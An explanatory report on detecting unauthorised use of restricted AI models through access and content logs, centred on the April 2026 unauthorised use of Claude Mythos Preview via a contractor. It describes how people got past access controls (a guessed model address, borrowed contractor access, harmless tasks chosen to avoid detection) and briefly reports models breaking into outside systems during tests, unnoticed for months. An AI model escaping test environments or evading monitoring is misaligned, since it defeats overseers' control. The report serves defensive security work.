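# Detecting unauthorised access to restricted AI models by logging and monitoring their use

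## Restricted models, and how people without permission reach them

A restricted model is an AI model that its developer offers only to organisations or people it has approved. Developers restrict a model when they think wider access would be dangerous, which in 2026 is mostly because the model is very good at finding and attacking weak points in software. Unauthorised access is any use of a restricted model by someone its developer has not approved. Restricted models normally run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so those computers can record each use. Logging means keeping these records, and monitoring means checking them, including for unapproved users.

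### Why Anthropic and OpenAI restrict some of their models

The American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws through which an attacker can break or enter a system), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. These findings come from Anthropic's own testing. A model that finds such flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to have it first. It set up a programme, also called Project Glasswing, that gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft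 and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations.

About 150 more organisations from over 15 countries followed in June, and each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company still held back a general release because, to its knowledge, nobody had yet built safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing the model. Anthropic later offered one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, and only vetted customers get Mythos.

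On 6 October 2026 Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into an enlarged scheme with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access, for work such as malware analysis and responding to break-ins, is open to individuals as well as organisations and has no default limit on users. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for this tier in two days. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's consent to find weaknesses, and it allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access, the tier for Glasswing members, covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that vary by tier. An independent researcher who passes an identity check may therefore now get access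 to a class of model that some 50 organisations could use in April.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift in April by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, away from limiting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, while a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse even less (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Trusted Access now operates under the name Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and accepts individual applicants. Daybreak Red gives access to the specialised cyber models and is for businesses, with a few exceptions.

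Admission to the upper tier gives users a model that completes far more requests for help with attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test using requests such as bypassing authentication or chaining several exploits (working attacks on flaws) together. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is built on, completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access. The test measures willingness more than skill, and the Cyber model did worse than Sol on another OpenAI test, which involved finding flaws and writing them up. There is stronger evidence of a gap in skill for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported in November that OpenAI rated the model "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and that it scored 48.5%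 on a test of exploiting known flaws, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. All these figures come from OpenAI itself. Daybreak Red customers need a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

Both programmes have grown, which makes intruders harder to spot. A developer with 50 partners can know each of them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that Daybreak has "thousands" of participants by OpenAI's count, so an unfamiliar name there is no cause for suspicion.

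### The path of one request

Much of the effort to keep out unauthorised users comes before anyone sends a request. An individual who applies to Anthropic's programme needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons the company might refuse an organisation even when it can identify it, such as the risk that someone diverts the capabilities to other users or compels the organisation to hand over access.

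Suppose a bank has passed this vetting for Red Team Access, and one of its engineers wants Mythos 5.2 to help attack a test copy of the bank's mobile app. Her software sends the request through the API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a model and receive its answers.

Each request carries a credential, such as a password, an API key or a hardware security key, to show that the user is allowed in. An API key is a long secret string that works for anybody who has copied it. Developers therefore try to make copies useless. Anthropic lets Defense Access customers on its developer console use only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will allow them none. Customers in the two higher tiers must already have API keys turned off there. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026)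 describes the replacement, short-lived credentials that cover only a defined scope and rely on the customer's own sign-in system to confirm the software's identity. For people who sign in by hand, OpenAI has required hardware keys on individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. A hardware key responds only to the genuine site, so a fake sign-in page collects nothing that a thief can reuse.

The next step is authentication, in which the system checks that the credential is genuine, has not expired and belongs to the bank's account. The system has no direct way to check whether the engineer is the one using the credential.

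A bank may have hundreds of employees with valid credentials but only a few dozen with permission to use Mythos. Authorisation is the check that the holder of a valid credential may use this particular model. On Anthropic's console, the bank's administrator attaches the permission to a workspace, a separate area within the bank's account, and adds the people who need the model. If the number of users exceeds the tier's limit, every workspace loses the permission until the number is back within the limit. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator turns it on for particular users or projects. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also come from a network address on an approved list, so a thief cannot use a stolen key from another network. Under both programmes, the developer approves the organisation and the organisation chooses the people, so the customer partly controls the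 permitted-user list (the organisations, people and accounts approved for the model). On Anthropic's Team plans, the customer does not choose, because every user on the plan gets access.

The model then answers or refuses the request. Classifiers, programs that screen requests and outputs, block some work even for approved users. In May, OpenAI gave credential theft and the exploitation of other people's systems as examples. These filters respond to the purpose of a request, so they don't stop an intruder who asks for help with ordinary code.

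Finally, the system writes a log entry. An access log records the circumstances of the request, such as the account, time and model, and a content log records the prompt and output. These logs provide the data for detecting unauthorised access but do not prevent it. Anthropic requires customers to accept 30 days' retention of their Mythos data by default so that it can monitor for misuse.

Detection is a separate task because an intruder who receives an answer has already passed every check. The entry in the access log looks like permitted use, with a valid credential, an approved account and a model that the account may call. To find the intruder, somebody has to compare the entry with other information, such as where the account usually connects from or whether the account holder remembers working that evening. This comparison happens after the answer has been sent, or at best at the same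 time, and it often yields a degree of suspicion rather than the yes or no of the earlier checks. It can also happen too late. For example, outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks in April 2026 before a reporter revealed it.

Developers also trust customers to carry out some preventive measures. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to formally state that they carry out background checks and use devices the organisation controls. If a customer lets such a control lapse, the developer may first notice through an odd pattern in its own records.

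### Six kinds of unauthorised access

People without permission reach a restricted model in six main ways, and each leaves a different trace.

| Kind | How it happens | What a log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | An outsider copies an approved user's password or key and signs in with it. | The approved account, often from an unfamiliar network address or at unusual hours. |
| Lent or shared credential | An approved user lets a colleague or friend use their sign-in. | One account active in two places at once, or busier than one person could be. If the two take turns in one office, probably nothing. |
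| Insider or contractor going beyond their permission | Someone with a proper sign-in to the developer's, a customer's or a contractor's systems uses a model they have no clearance for. | A known person on a familiar network, using a model outside their permission. The log has to name the person, and not just the company's account. |
| Account opened under false pretences | An applicant passes vetting with an invented identity or purpose. | An approved account doing plausible work. The lie is in the application, though a shared device or payment card may tie the account to others. |
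| Access bought from a reseller | A middleman with an account passes on strangers' requests for money. | One account with heavy traffic at all hours on unrelated subjects. The buyers themselves do not appear. |
| Server left open without authentication | A company runs a machine that forwards requests to the model, and anyone who finds its address can use it. | In the developer's log, the server's own valid credential. In the server's log, if it keeps one, unknown addresses. |

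In nearly every row, the developer's log shows a valid credential on an approved account, so the signs of unauthorised access are in how the account is used. Some of these signs have innocent explanations. For example, an engineer who travels will connect from unfamiliar addresses.

Resale is especially hard to tell from legitimate business. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access, sharing it with third parties or proxying it (passing other people's requests through their own account). But OpenAI and Anthropic both let approved security firms do work for clients. Under Anthropic's rules for such managed services, the firm's own staff operate the model, and the client receives finished reports but never prompts the model or sees its raw output. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* also limits access to the approved partner and does not extend it to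 the partner's customers. In the access log, a firm that tests software for thirty clients could look much like a reseller, because both can send a lot of traffic on unrelated subjects from a single account. The difference is who typed the prompts, which the developer's log may not record.

### Unauthorised access and misuse

Misuse means using a model for a forbidden purpose, whether or not the user is approved. It often occurs together with unauthorised access, but either can occur alone.

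| | No harmful purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved user** | Permitted use: a bank's security team scans the bank's own code. | Misuse alone: an approved tester uses the model to extort a company. |
| **Unapproved user** | Unauthorised access alone: a curious outsider with a borrowed sign-in builds a website. | Both: a criminal with a stolen key writes an exploit for a hospital's network. |

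The columns depend on what somebody asked for, so the evidence is mainly in the content log and the results of the classifiers that screen prompts and outputs. To tell the rows apart, a developer has to know who was asking, which it can check using the access log and the permitted-user list. A developer that watches only for dangerous prompts will miss the curious outsider, whose prompts are harmless. It still has reason to find that person, who has passed no vetting, agreed to no terms, may ask for something worse later, and came through a gap that others can use.

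In the two companies' documents, "authorised" mostly means that the owner of a system has agreed to let someone attack it in a security test. This is separate from the developer's permission to use the model. A tester approved by the developer commits misuse by attacking a system without its owner's consent, while one who has that consent but uses a friend's account has gained unauthorised access to the model.

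### Theft of the model itself

In all six kinds of unauthorised access, the model stays on the machines of the developer or its cloud partner. An intruder who steals the model's weights, the files of numbers that constitute it, can instead run a copy on their own machines. The thief needs no credential and sends the developer no requests, so this use does not appear in the developer's access log. The copying may leave traces in the developer's internal records of storage systems and outgoing network traffic, but those records do not cover later use. The developer also cannot cut off access to a stolen copy, as it can by cancelling a stolen API key.

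## The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Nearly everything known about this case comes from one news report, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which was based on an unnamed person and on documentation Bloomberg had seen. Anthropic has confirmed much less. The table lists the events in order, with the source of each fact.

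| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it to a limited number of organisations. | Anthropic |
| 7 April | A handful of people in a private online forum got access to the model. | Bloomberg's unnamed source |
| 7 to 21 April | The group used the model regularly. | The same source |
| 21 April | Bloomberg published its report. | Public record |
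| 21 to 22 April | Anthropic said that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through one contractor's systems, and that it had no evidence of effects on its own. | Anthropic |

Other outlets soon repeated the story, among them Arab News in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) and The Decoder in *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They credit Bloomberg, so they don't independently confirm its account.

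### How the group got in

A post on the technology forum Slashdot, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, reproduces a longer passage of the Bloomberg article. According to the source, the group met in a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. The group reached Mythos by using access the source had through a job at an outside contractor of Anthropic, and by making an educated guess at the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that works with several AI developers on training, had revealed details of that format.

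Bloomberg's source appears from this passage to have been the contractor. The contractor could describe the events first-hand, which gives the account some weight. But someone who took part and feared reprisals also had a reason to present the group as harmless.

Some later accounts differ from Bloomberg's. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* refers to "compromised contractor credentials", which suggests that someone stole them. The Bloomberg passage describes a worker using their own access, which looks more like a contractor going beyond their permission and sharing the access with friends. A contractor on a familiar network is harder to detect than a thief. It is not publicly known whether the other members signed in themselves or worked through the contractor's connection.

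The guess alone should not have been enough, because the authorisation check should still have stopped anyone without permission to use Mythos. If the contractor's account got an answer from Mythos, there are two likely explanations. The account may have had permission, perhaps because the contractor's job was to evaluate Anthropic's models. Or the check may have been missing or too broad, letting an account with permission for some models use others.

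The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* called the case a vendor's security failure as much as a failure by Anthropic to govern its model. That may be right, but it depends on which company was responsible for checking that users had permission to use Mythos, and neither Anthropic nor the contractor appears to have said.

### What the group did with the model

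The source told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. The source said it had given Mythos no cybersecurity tasks and had instead tried things like building simple websites, to try to avoid detection by Anthropic. The group could also use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models", the source said, according to Slashdot's extract.

To support this account, the source showed screenshots to Bloomberg and demonstrated the model live. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos then, but much weaker evidence that the access began on 7 April, and almost no evidence of what the group had asked for on other days. Screenshots can help with both questions, but the person showing them selects them. A complete content log would be the best way to check the claim that nobody attempted anything dangerous.

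If the source was truthful, the group accessed the model without authorisation but did not misuse it. The choice of harmless tasks suggests the group expected Anthropic to look for dangerous prompts. Anyone who checked the access log could still have seen the requests, even if they were only for building websites.

### What Anthropic confirmed

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview", and that the claimed access was in one of its "third-party vendor environments". A vendor environment is a set of computer systems that an outside contractor runs and its staff use to reach a developer's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted the statement on 22 April, and Anthropic sent the same statement to the business news site PYMNTS, which published *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

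This wording confirms an investigation but does not confirm that outsiders used the model. Anthropic added that it had no evidence that the activity had affected its core systems or spread beyond the vendor environment. That lack of evidence would mean a good deal if Anthropic had detailed logs from the environment and the systems connected to it, but little if the logs were thin. The statement is also consistent with everything Bloomberg's source said, since a group could use Mythos for two weeks through a contractor's systems without breaking into anything else.

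Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access and its discovery. Here it was at most 14 days, if the source gave the right starting date and Anthropic had not found the group earlier. The access may have lasted longer. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article, cited Bloomberg as reporting that the group still had access. The technology site VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut the group off, whether it knew exactly how they got in, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities.

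### Should Anthropic's logs have stopped it?

Two days after the Bloomberg report, The Verge published *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026), for which Hart interviewed the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik. He pointed out that Anthropic can "log and track model use". This should make it possible to stop unauthorised or malicious use, especially of Mythos, because Anthropic meant to give it to very few users and anyone else ought to stand out.

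Olejnik also thought that Anthropic should have anticipated the incident. He called it an "entirely imaginable" failure, of a kind the security industry has dealt with routinely for 20 years. Guessing an address from a known pattern is a standard technique, and the Mercor breach was public before Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic could therefore have changed the pattern, or watched more closely for people using it to guess addresses.

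Hart went further and concluded that Anthropic "evidently" wasn't monitoring closely enough. This is plausible, given two weeks of unnoticed use, but three missing facts make it hard to be sure.

Anthropic's logs may not have covered the vendor environment in enough detail to show who was using Mythos. Requests that reached a model on Anthropic's own machines should have left entries in its logs, but those entries may have named only the contractor's company. If several of the company's staff shared one account, Anthropic could see that the company was using Mythos but not which person was using it. The contractor may have kept better records, or none.

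It is also unknown whether an alert fired. A reporter made the case public, but Anthropic's systems may still have flagged it. An alert could have been waiting in a queue, or an analyst could have dismissed it because the account was valid. Anthropic's reference to "a report" weakly suggests that it learned of the access from outside, but a company that already had suspicions might have used the same words.

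The strength of Olejnik's argument depends mainly on whether the contractor's account was entitled to use Mythos. If it wasn't, the argument is very strong, because the log would have paired a restricted model with an account that had no permission for it, and a comparison with the permitted-user list could have exposed this on the first day. If the account was entitled, the same comparison would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic would have had to notice odd behaviour, such as an evaluator who kept building websites, which is a much less certain sign. The group's reported access to several other unreleased models is equally consistent with broad permission for evaluation work and with a faulty permission check.

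Later events support Olejnik's premise that Anthropic can keep and search large numbers of records. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had searched about that many transcripts for tests in which its own models had reached the open internet. The same events show that records may not be checked in time. According to a letter by the US congressman Greg Casar (2026), the earliest break-in by a model during those tests happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. This problem was different from the outsiders' use of Mythos, and it does not show what Anthropic recorded in the other contractor's systems.

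Olejnik is probably right that the access was preventable. On the reported facts, either an account without permission to use the model could reach it, or people without permission shared an account that had it. Companies have known for years how to guard against both. It is less clear that ordinary monitoring by Anthropic would have caught the access, because that depends on whether the account had permission and on records that nobody outside the two companies has seen.

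### How many people a limited release includes

Olejnik's argument relies on the release being small. But David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software security company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access at the some 40 companies to which Anthropic had limited the model. He said a leak "was bound to happen" and became more likely with each organisation that Anthropic added.

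"Thousands" is Lindner's estimate, but a believable one, since 50 organisations with 40 users each would make 2,000 people. Fortune's figure of 40 companies is a little low, since it seems to leave out the eleven named partners. According to Bloomberg's source, the group came in through a contractor that evaluated models. A count of partner companies leaves out the staff of such contractors, who could also let an outsider in.

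Lindner and Olejnik can both be right, because Lindner was talking about the chance that someone with access will pass it on, which grows with the number of people who have it, and Olejnik was talking about whether the developer can notice. A computer can compare requests with a list of 2,000 names almost as easily as with a list of 50. Keeping the list correct is harder when people at dozens of companies join projects, leave them and change jobs.

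Commentators also disagreed about whether other intruders had got in. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had access, the model had "already been breached by China". The blogger John Gruber asked in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) why people shouldn't assume the same of Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies. Neither offered evidence beyond the ease of the reported access. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said, more cautiously, that many people could gain such access without sophisticated means.

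The Discord group's access is some reason to think a foreign state could have gained access too, because an intelligence agency could recruit or bribe a contractor. But the reported method required a contractor, so guessing an address wasn't enough. Searching Anthropic's and the contracting company's logs for similar use by other accounts would be a better way to find out whether others gained access. Neither company has published the results of such a search, if it has made one.

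### What Anthropic and officials have said since

As of December 2026, neither Anthropic nor any regulator or legislator appears to have published findings about the April access. The OECD's incident database entry, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), mentions ongoing investigations and closer oversight in the United States, Europe and Australia. But an AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, warns readers not to treat it as its official view, so it is weak evidence that any regulator was looking into this incident.

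Much of the official interest in Mythos was about who should be allowed to use it. On 13 May Anthropic gave a closed briefing to the Homeland Security Committee of the US House of Representatives. Attendees described a live demonstration and questions about computing power and federal agencies' use of the model, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Their accounts do not mention the Discord group, although committee members may have raised it in private. A European Commission spokesperson quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, spoke about getting access for the Commission itself. Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic about Project Glasswing to object to confidentiality agreements that stopped partners from sharing the flaws they found, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking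 Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

The US government restricted access to the successor models in June, apparently for another reason. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including that of foreign employees in the United States. An account on the website of the Office of Representative Liccardo connects the order to a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said this warning appeared to have triggered the order.

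Anthropic also introduced its 30-day retention rule after the April access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that the rule came in with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and overrides contracts that had ruled out any storage. The stored data would help Anthropic reconstruct a similar incident if it found out before the data was deleted. There is no public sign that the April case prompted the change.

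Members of Congress later asked about logging in a contractor's systems, but after a different incident. On 10 August, 22 members of the House wrote to Anthropic about models that had broken into three organisations during tests run with Irregular, an outside evaluator. They asked what logging and monitoring Irregular had in place, and whether Anthropic had helped to design or review it (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). In a follow-up on 2 September, Casar complained that Anthropic had not released the logs, and asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test systems and whose job it was to review them. The same questions remain unanswered for the vendor environment through which the Discord group reportedly reached Mythos.

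## What is recorded when a model is used, and who holds the record

How much a log can show about an incident like the one in April depends on which details it records for each request and which company keeps it. One request can leave entries with the developer, a cloud company, a contractor and the customer, and the developer often does not hold the entry that names the person who made it.

### One entry in an access log

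The table shows an invented entry for a request from the bank engineer described earlier.

| Field | Invented value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 November 2026, 21:42:08 UTC | When did the request arrive? |
| Request number | 7f3a-0091 | Which prompt and output in the content log belong to this entry? |
| Account | Example Bank, workspace "app-security" | Which customer is responsible, and which part of it? |
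| Credential | Short-lived credential for the program "mobile-app-tester" | What did the sender present to be let in? |
| Person | (empty) | Whose sign-in was it, if anyone's? |
| Network address | 203.0.113.24 | Where did the connection come from? |
| Client software | Python library, version 3.1 | What kind of program sent the request? |
| Model | Mythos 5.2 | Is this a model the account may use? |
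| Tokens | 18,400 in, 2,950 out | How much text went in and came out? |
| Outcome | Answered | Did the model answer, did a classifier block the request, or did the permission check reject it? |

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes and that developers charge for.

The time and token count are more reliable than the name and version of the sender's program, because the developer's machines record them. The program reports its own name and version, so an intruder can make it report anything. A network address is harder to fake, because the response has to reach it, but it may belong to a gateway that carries the whole bank's traffic. The outcome field matters most when a request fails. Somebody guessing at the location of an unreleased model, as the Discord group reportedly did, may send a run of rejected requests before finding it, and a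 log of only successful requests would omit them.

The person field is empty because the bank's test program signed in, rather than the engineer. Any of the dozen engineers who can start that program could have caused the request, as could an unattended nightly job or an intruder on the machine.

An entry with the engineer's name would be better evidence, but it would still only mean that someone used her sign-in. Even if she signs in with a hardware key, she could lend it to a colleague, and malicious software could send requests through a session she had already opened. To identify who sent the request, an investigator needs records that the developer doesn't have, such as the bank's own log of who started the program that evening.

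Real log formats leave out some of these fields. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes the log format for Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* contains the time, account, model, token counts and request number. It also contains the prompt and the output, up to 100 kilobytes each, so it is both an access log and a content log. The format has no field for the network address, the client software or the outcome. An analyst who wants to know whether a familiar account has started connecting from abroad must look elsewhere, for example in CloudTrail, AWS's general audit log. The "region" field in the Bedrock format refers to Amazon's data centres, not the caller's location.

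The identity field in the AWS format holds the names of a role and a session. A role is a set of permissions that many people or programs can take on. AWS fills in the field automatically, but whoever starts a session can usually choose its name. How far a session named after the engineer can be trusted therefore depends on the bank's rules for naming sessions.

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for company security chiefs, lists these fields for an audit log: the user or AI agent, the model, the time, the input and output, the tools and data the model used, and whether each action succeeded. A log with these fields would work well for reconstructing what a model did, but less well for finding a stolen credential, because the list doesn't include a network address.

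Separate entries record changes to permissions. *AI & Inference Audit Events*, from the access-control software company Teleport, gives samples for events such as adding a model to a policy's list of allowed models or replacing the stored key for a developer's API. Each sample has a time, a network address and a user, although in many the user is a long machine-generated identifier. Entries like these can show who gave an account permission to use a model, and when. In the April case, they might settle whether the contractor's account was meant to have access to Mythos.

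### What the providers keep by default

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the governance tools that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AWS offer, using documentation from 22 May 2026. It rates one of these tools, a system that identifies the account behind each request and keeps a traceable record, as available from all four companies. This rating means the technology is on the market, but a customer may still have to switch it on. The table adds information from the companies' later documentation, including OpenAI's page on data controls, Google Cloud's page on abuse monitoring and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

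| Provider | What it keeps without being asked | What the customer must switch on | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Nothing for these logs. Leaving content out of them needs OpenAI's approval. | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's own platform | Prompts and outputs for Mythos, as a default condition of use | Nothing for these records | Anthropic |
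| Google Cloud (Vertex AI) | Changes made by administrators; every prompt and response for Mythos and Fable; for most other models, prompts that a classifier flags | Logs of who used a service or its data; full logs of requests and responses in the customer's own database | Google for its own copy, the customer for the logs it switches on, and Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 content |
| Amazon Bedrock | Every prompt and output for Fable; for most OpenAI models, those that a classifier flags | The per-request log described above | AWS for its own copy, the customer for the per-request log |

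By default, customers on both cloud platforms get little or no record of their own staff's requests. Google's default log would show the bank who had changed a permission, but not who had then used the model. A bank that wants full request logs for another developer's model on Google's platform also has to send its requests to an address tied to one region. Ansari found that the global and multi-region addresses do not support this logging.

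Providers keep their own copies mainly to detect abuse. AWS runs automated checks on the Fable traffic it stores, and its abuse-detection page says staff may review what a classifier flags. Such checks would probably miss harmless requests like those the Discord group reportedly made.

A provider can keep an access log even if it does not store a customer's prompts. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from "system data", which covers account details, usage statistics and profiles of people who use the service directly, such as a customer's staff. Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, which keeps customer content out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs. System data is by definition not customer content, so OpenAI can presumably still tell which account used which model, and roughly when.

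According to OpenAI, customers with ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu plans can also export logs and metadata from their workspace to their own security tools. A customer such as a bank can then check for outsiders using its workspace. It is better placed to do this than OpenAI because it knows who works there.

#### Who gets the content when a cloud company runs the model

Anthropic can hold different records of the same model's use depending on which cloud runs it, and the rules have changed within months. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS blocked requests from customers who had not agreed to let it pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed with AWS.

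By late November, AWS had gone back to keeping the data itself. *Data retention* says that AWS stores Fable prompts and outputs and may review them, because the model's developer requires human review, but does not share them with the developer. The June version named Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5, while the November version names only Fable models.

In late August, the sharing rule still applied to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Google's platform. Google gets permission to keep its own copy through its Advanced AI Safety Addendum, a contract in which the customer instructs Google Cloud to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account and to review them, using human reviewers if necessary. The addendum allows Google to keep them for up to 60 days. Ansari also gives this figure, but the figure on Google's abuse-monitoring page is 30 days.

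An intruder who uses several clouds could benefit from these differences. Anthropic can search for a pattern across its own platform and any cloud that shares records with it. To extend the search to Fable traffic on Bedrock, it would have to ask AWS.

Ansari left out Microsoft Azure on the grounds that its OpenAI service is essentially OpenAI's product inside Microsoft's own business controls. That may be a fair reason in a survey of which tools exist, but it doesn't establish who holds the logs. AWS also offers OpenAI's models, through Bedrock, yet it keeps the flagged traffic itself and does not pass it to OpenAI. A company that uses OpenAI's models through Azure would need to check Microsoft's terms and its own logging settings rather than assume that OpenAI's defaults apply.

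### The same request by four routes

Suppose now that the engineer's request can reach a restricted model in four ways. Her name gets lost at a different point on each.

| Route | Last system that knows who she is | What the developer's log can name |
|---|---|---|
| Direct to the developer | The developer's, if she signs in herself; otherwise the bank's | Her account, or the bank's program |
| Through a cloud platform | The bank's sign-in system, or the cloud company's if the bank sets up individual identities | At most what the cloud company passes on |
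| Through a contractor's system | The contractor's | The contractor's account |
| Through the bank's own application | The application | The application's credential |

On the direct route, the bank decides whether her name reaches the developer. If she signs in to Anthropic's console herself, Anthropic sees her account. If her program uses the short-lived credentials described earlier, the bank's sign-in system confirms the program's identity, and her name never leaves the bank. This also makes limits on the number of users harder to enforce. A bank with Red Team Access may have up to 75 users, but a program that counts as one user could serve many more people.

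On the cloud route, Amazon or Google, rather than the developer, checks the credential. If the bank has switched on Bedrock's per-request log, it can see which role and session made each request. AWS says it does not share prompts and outputs with the model's developer. Its pages on retention and abuse detection do not mention sharing role or session names, so Anthropic probably couldn't identify the engineer even if it suspected somebody at the bank was misusing the model.

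When the engineer reaches the model through the contractor, the contractor's system may forward her requests under one company account. The same is possible in the April case. Her name will be available later only if the contractor recorded it and is willing to hand it over.

Ansari distinguishes the developer of a model, the deployer who runs it or builds it into a service, and the user. Most of the monitoring in the survey relies on an honest deployer. Ansari judges that account identification and request tracing are adequate against a dishonest deployer with few resources, but inadequate against one that has the resources of a state and can run models on its own machines. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not test results. Records can also fail when a contractor is honest but has never set up individual sign-ins.

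The bank may instead build an assistant for its staff that calls the model in the background. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such applications work. The application checks who the user is and what she may do, then combines her question with other material and sends the result to the model. The model may return a tool call, such as a database search. The application runs the tool and sends the model a second, longer prompt to get the final answer. When a tool is used, the developer therefore receives at least two requests for one question, all from the bank's server and under the application's credential, so it cannot tell from the number of requests how many people are using the application.

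Zhang and colleagues argue that operators should keep audit logs across the whole application, not just at the model. This would preserve the link between the engineer and her requests, at least inside the bank. But their proposal covers threats specific to language models, such as instructions hidden in a web page, and leaves out ordinary software weaknesses. To find an outsider using a stolen staff password, the bank would also need conventional records of who signed in to the application, from where and on what device.

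### How the individual's identity could reach the developer

Individual credentials are the most direct solution. If every person has their own sign-in and the intermediate systems pass it on, the developer can check each one without relying on the customer's word. This works well for a few dozen security testers but is awkward for an application with 10,000 users. It does not help with scheduled jobs, because no person is making the request when they run.

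A per-user identifier is a label that the customer's software attaches to each request to show which of its users is asking. Bedrock's log has a place for such labels, an optional field for tags supplied by the caller. The label does not have to be a name. The bank could compute it as

*u* = HMAC(*k*, employee number)

where HMAC is a standard function that turns a secret key *k* and a piece of text into a fixed-length code. The same employee always gets the same code, and nobody without *k* can work back to the employee. The secret key is important. If the bank used an ordinary hash function, which has no key, anyone with a list of its 20,000 employee numbers could compute all 20,000 codes and match them up.

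With these codes, a developer could notice that 83 different people were using an account limited to 75, or that one person seemed to be working in two countries at once. It could also ask the bank who was behind a particular code. But the customer's software adds the code to each request, and the developer cannot independently verify it. A customer that secretly resold access could put one employee's code on every request. The developer could make this riskier by picking requests at random and asking the customer for the matching entries in its sign-in log.

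Sharing logs by contract suits contractors, who already have the records or could easily create them. Google's addendum shows that providers can make record-keeping a condition of access to a powerful model. A similar clause could require a contractor to record a named person for every request and send those entries to the developer each day. The contractor's and developer's logs would need a common request number, because matching entries by time and size becomes unreliable when a busy system sends several similar requests a second.

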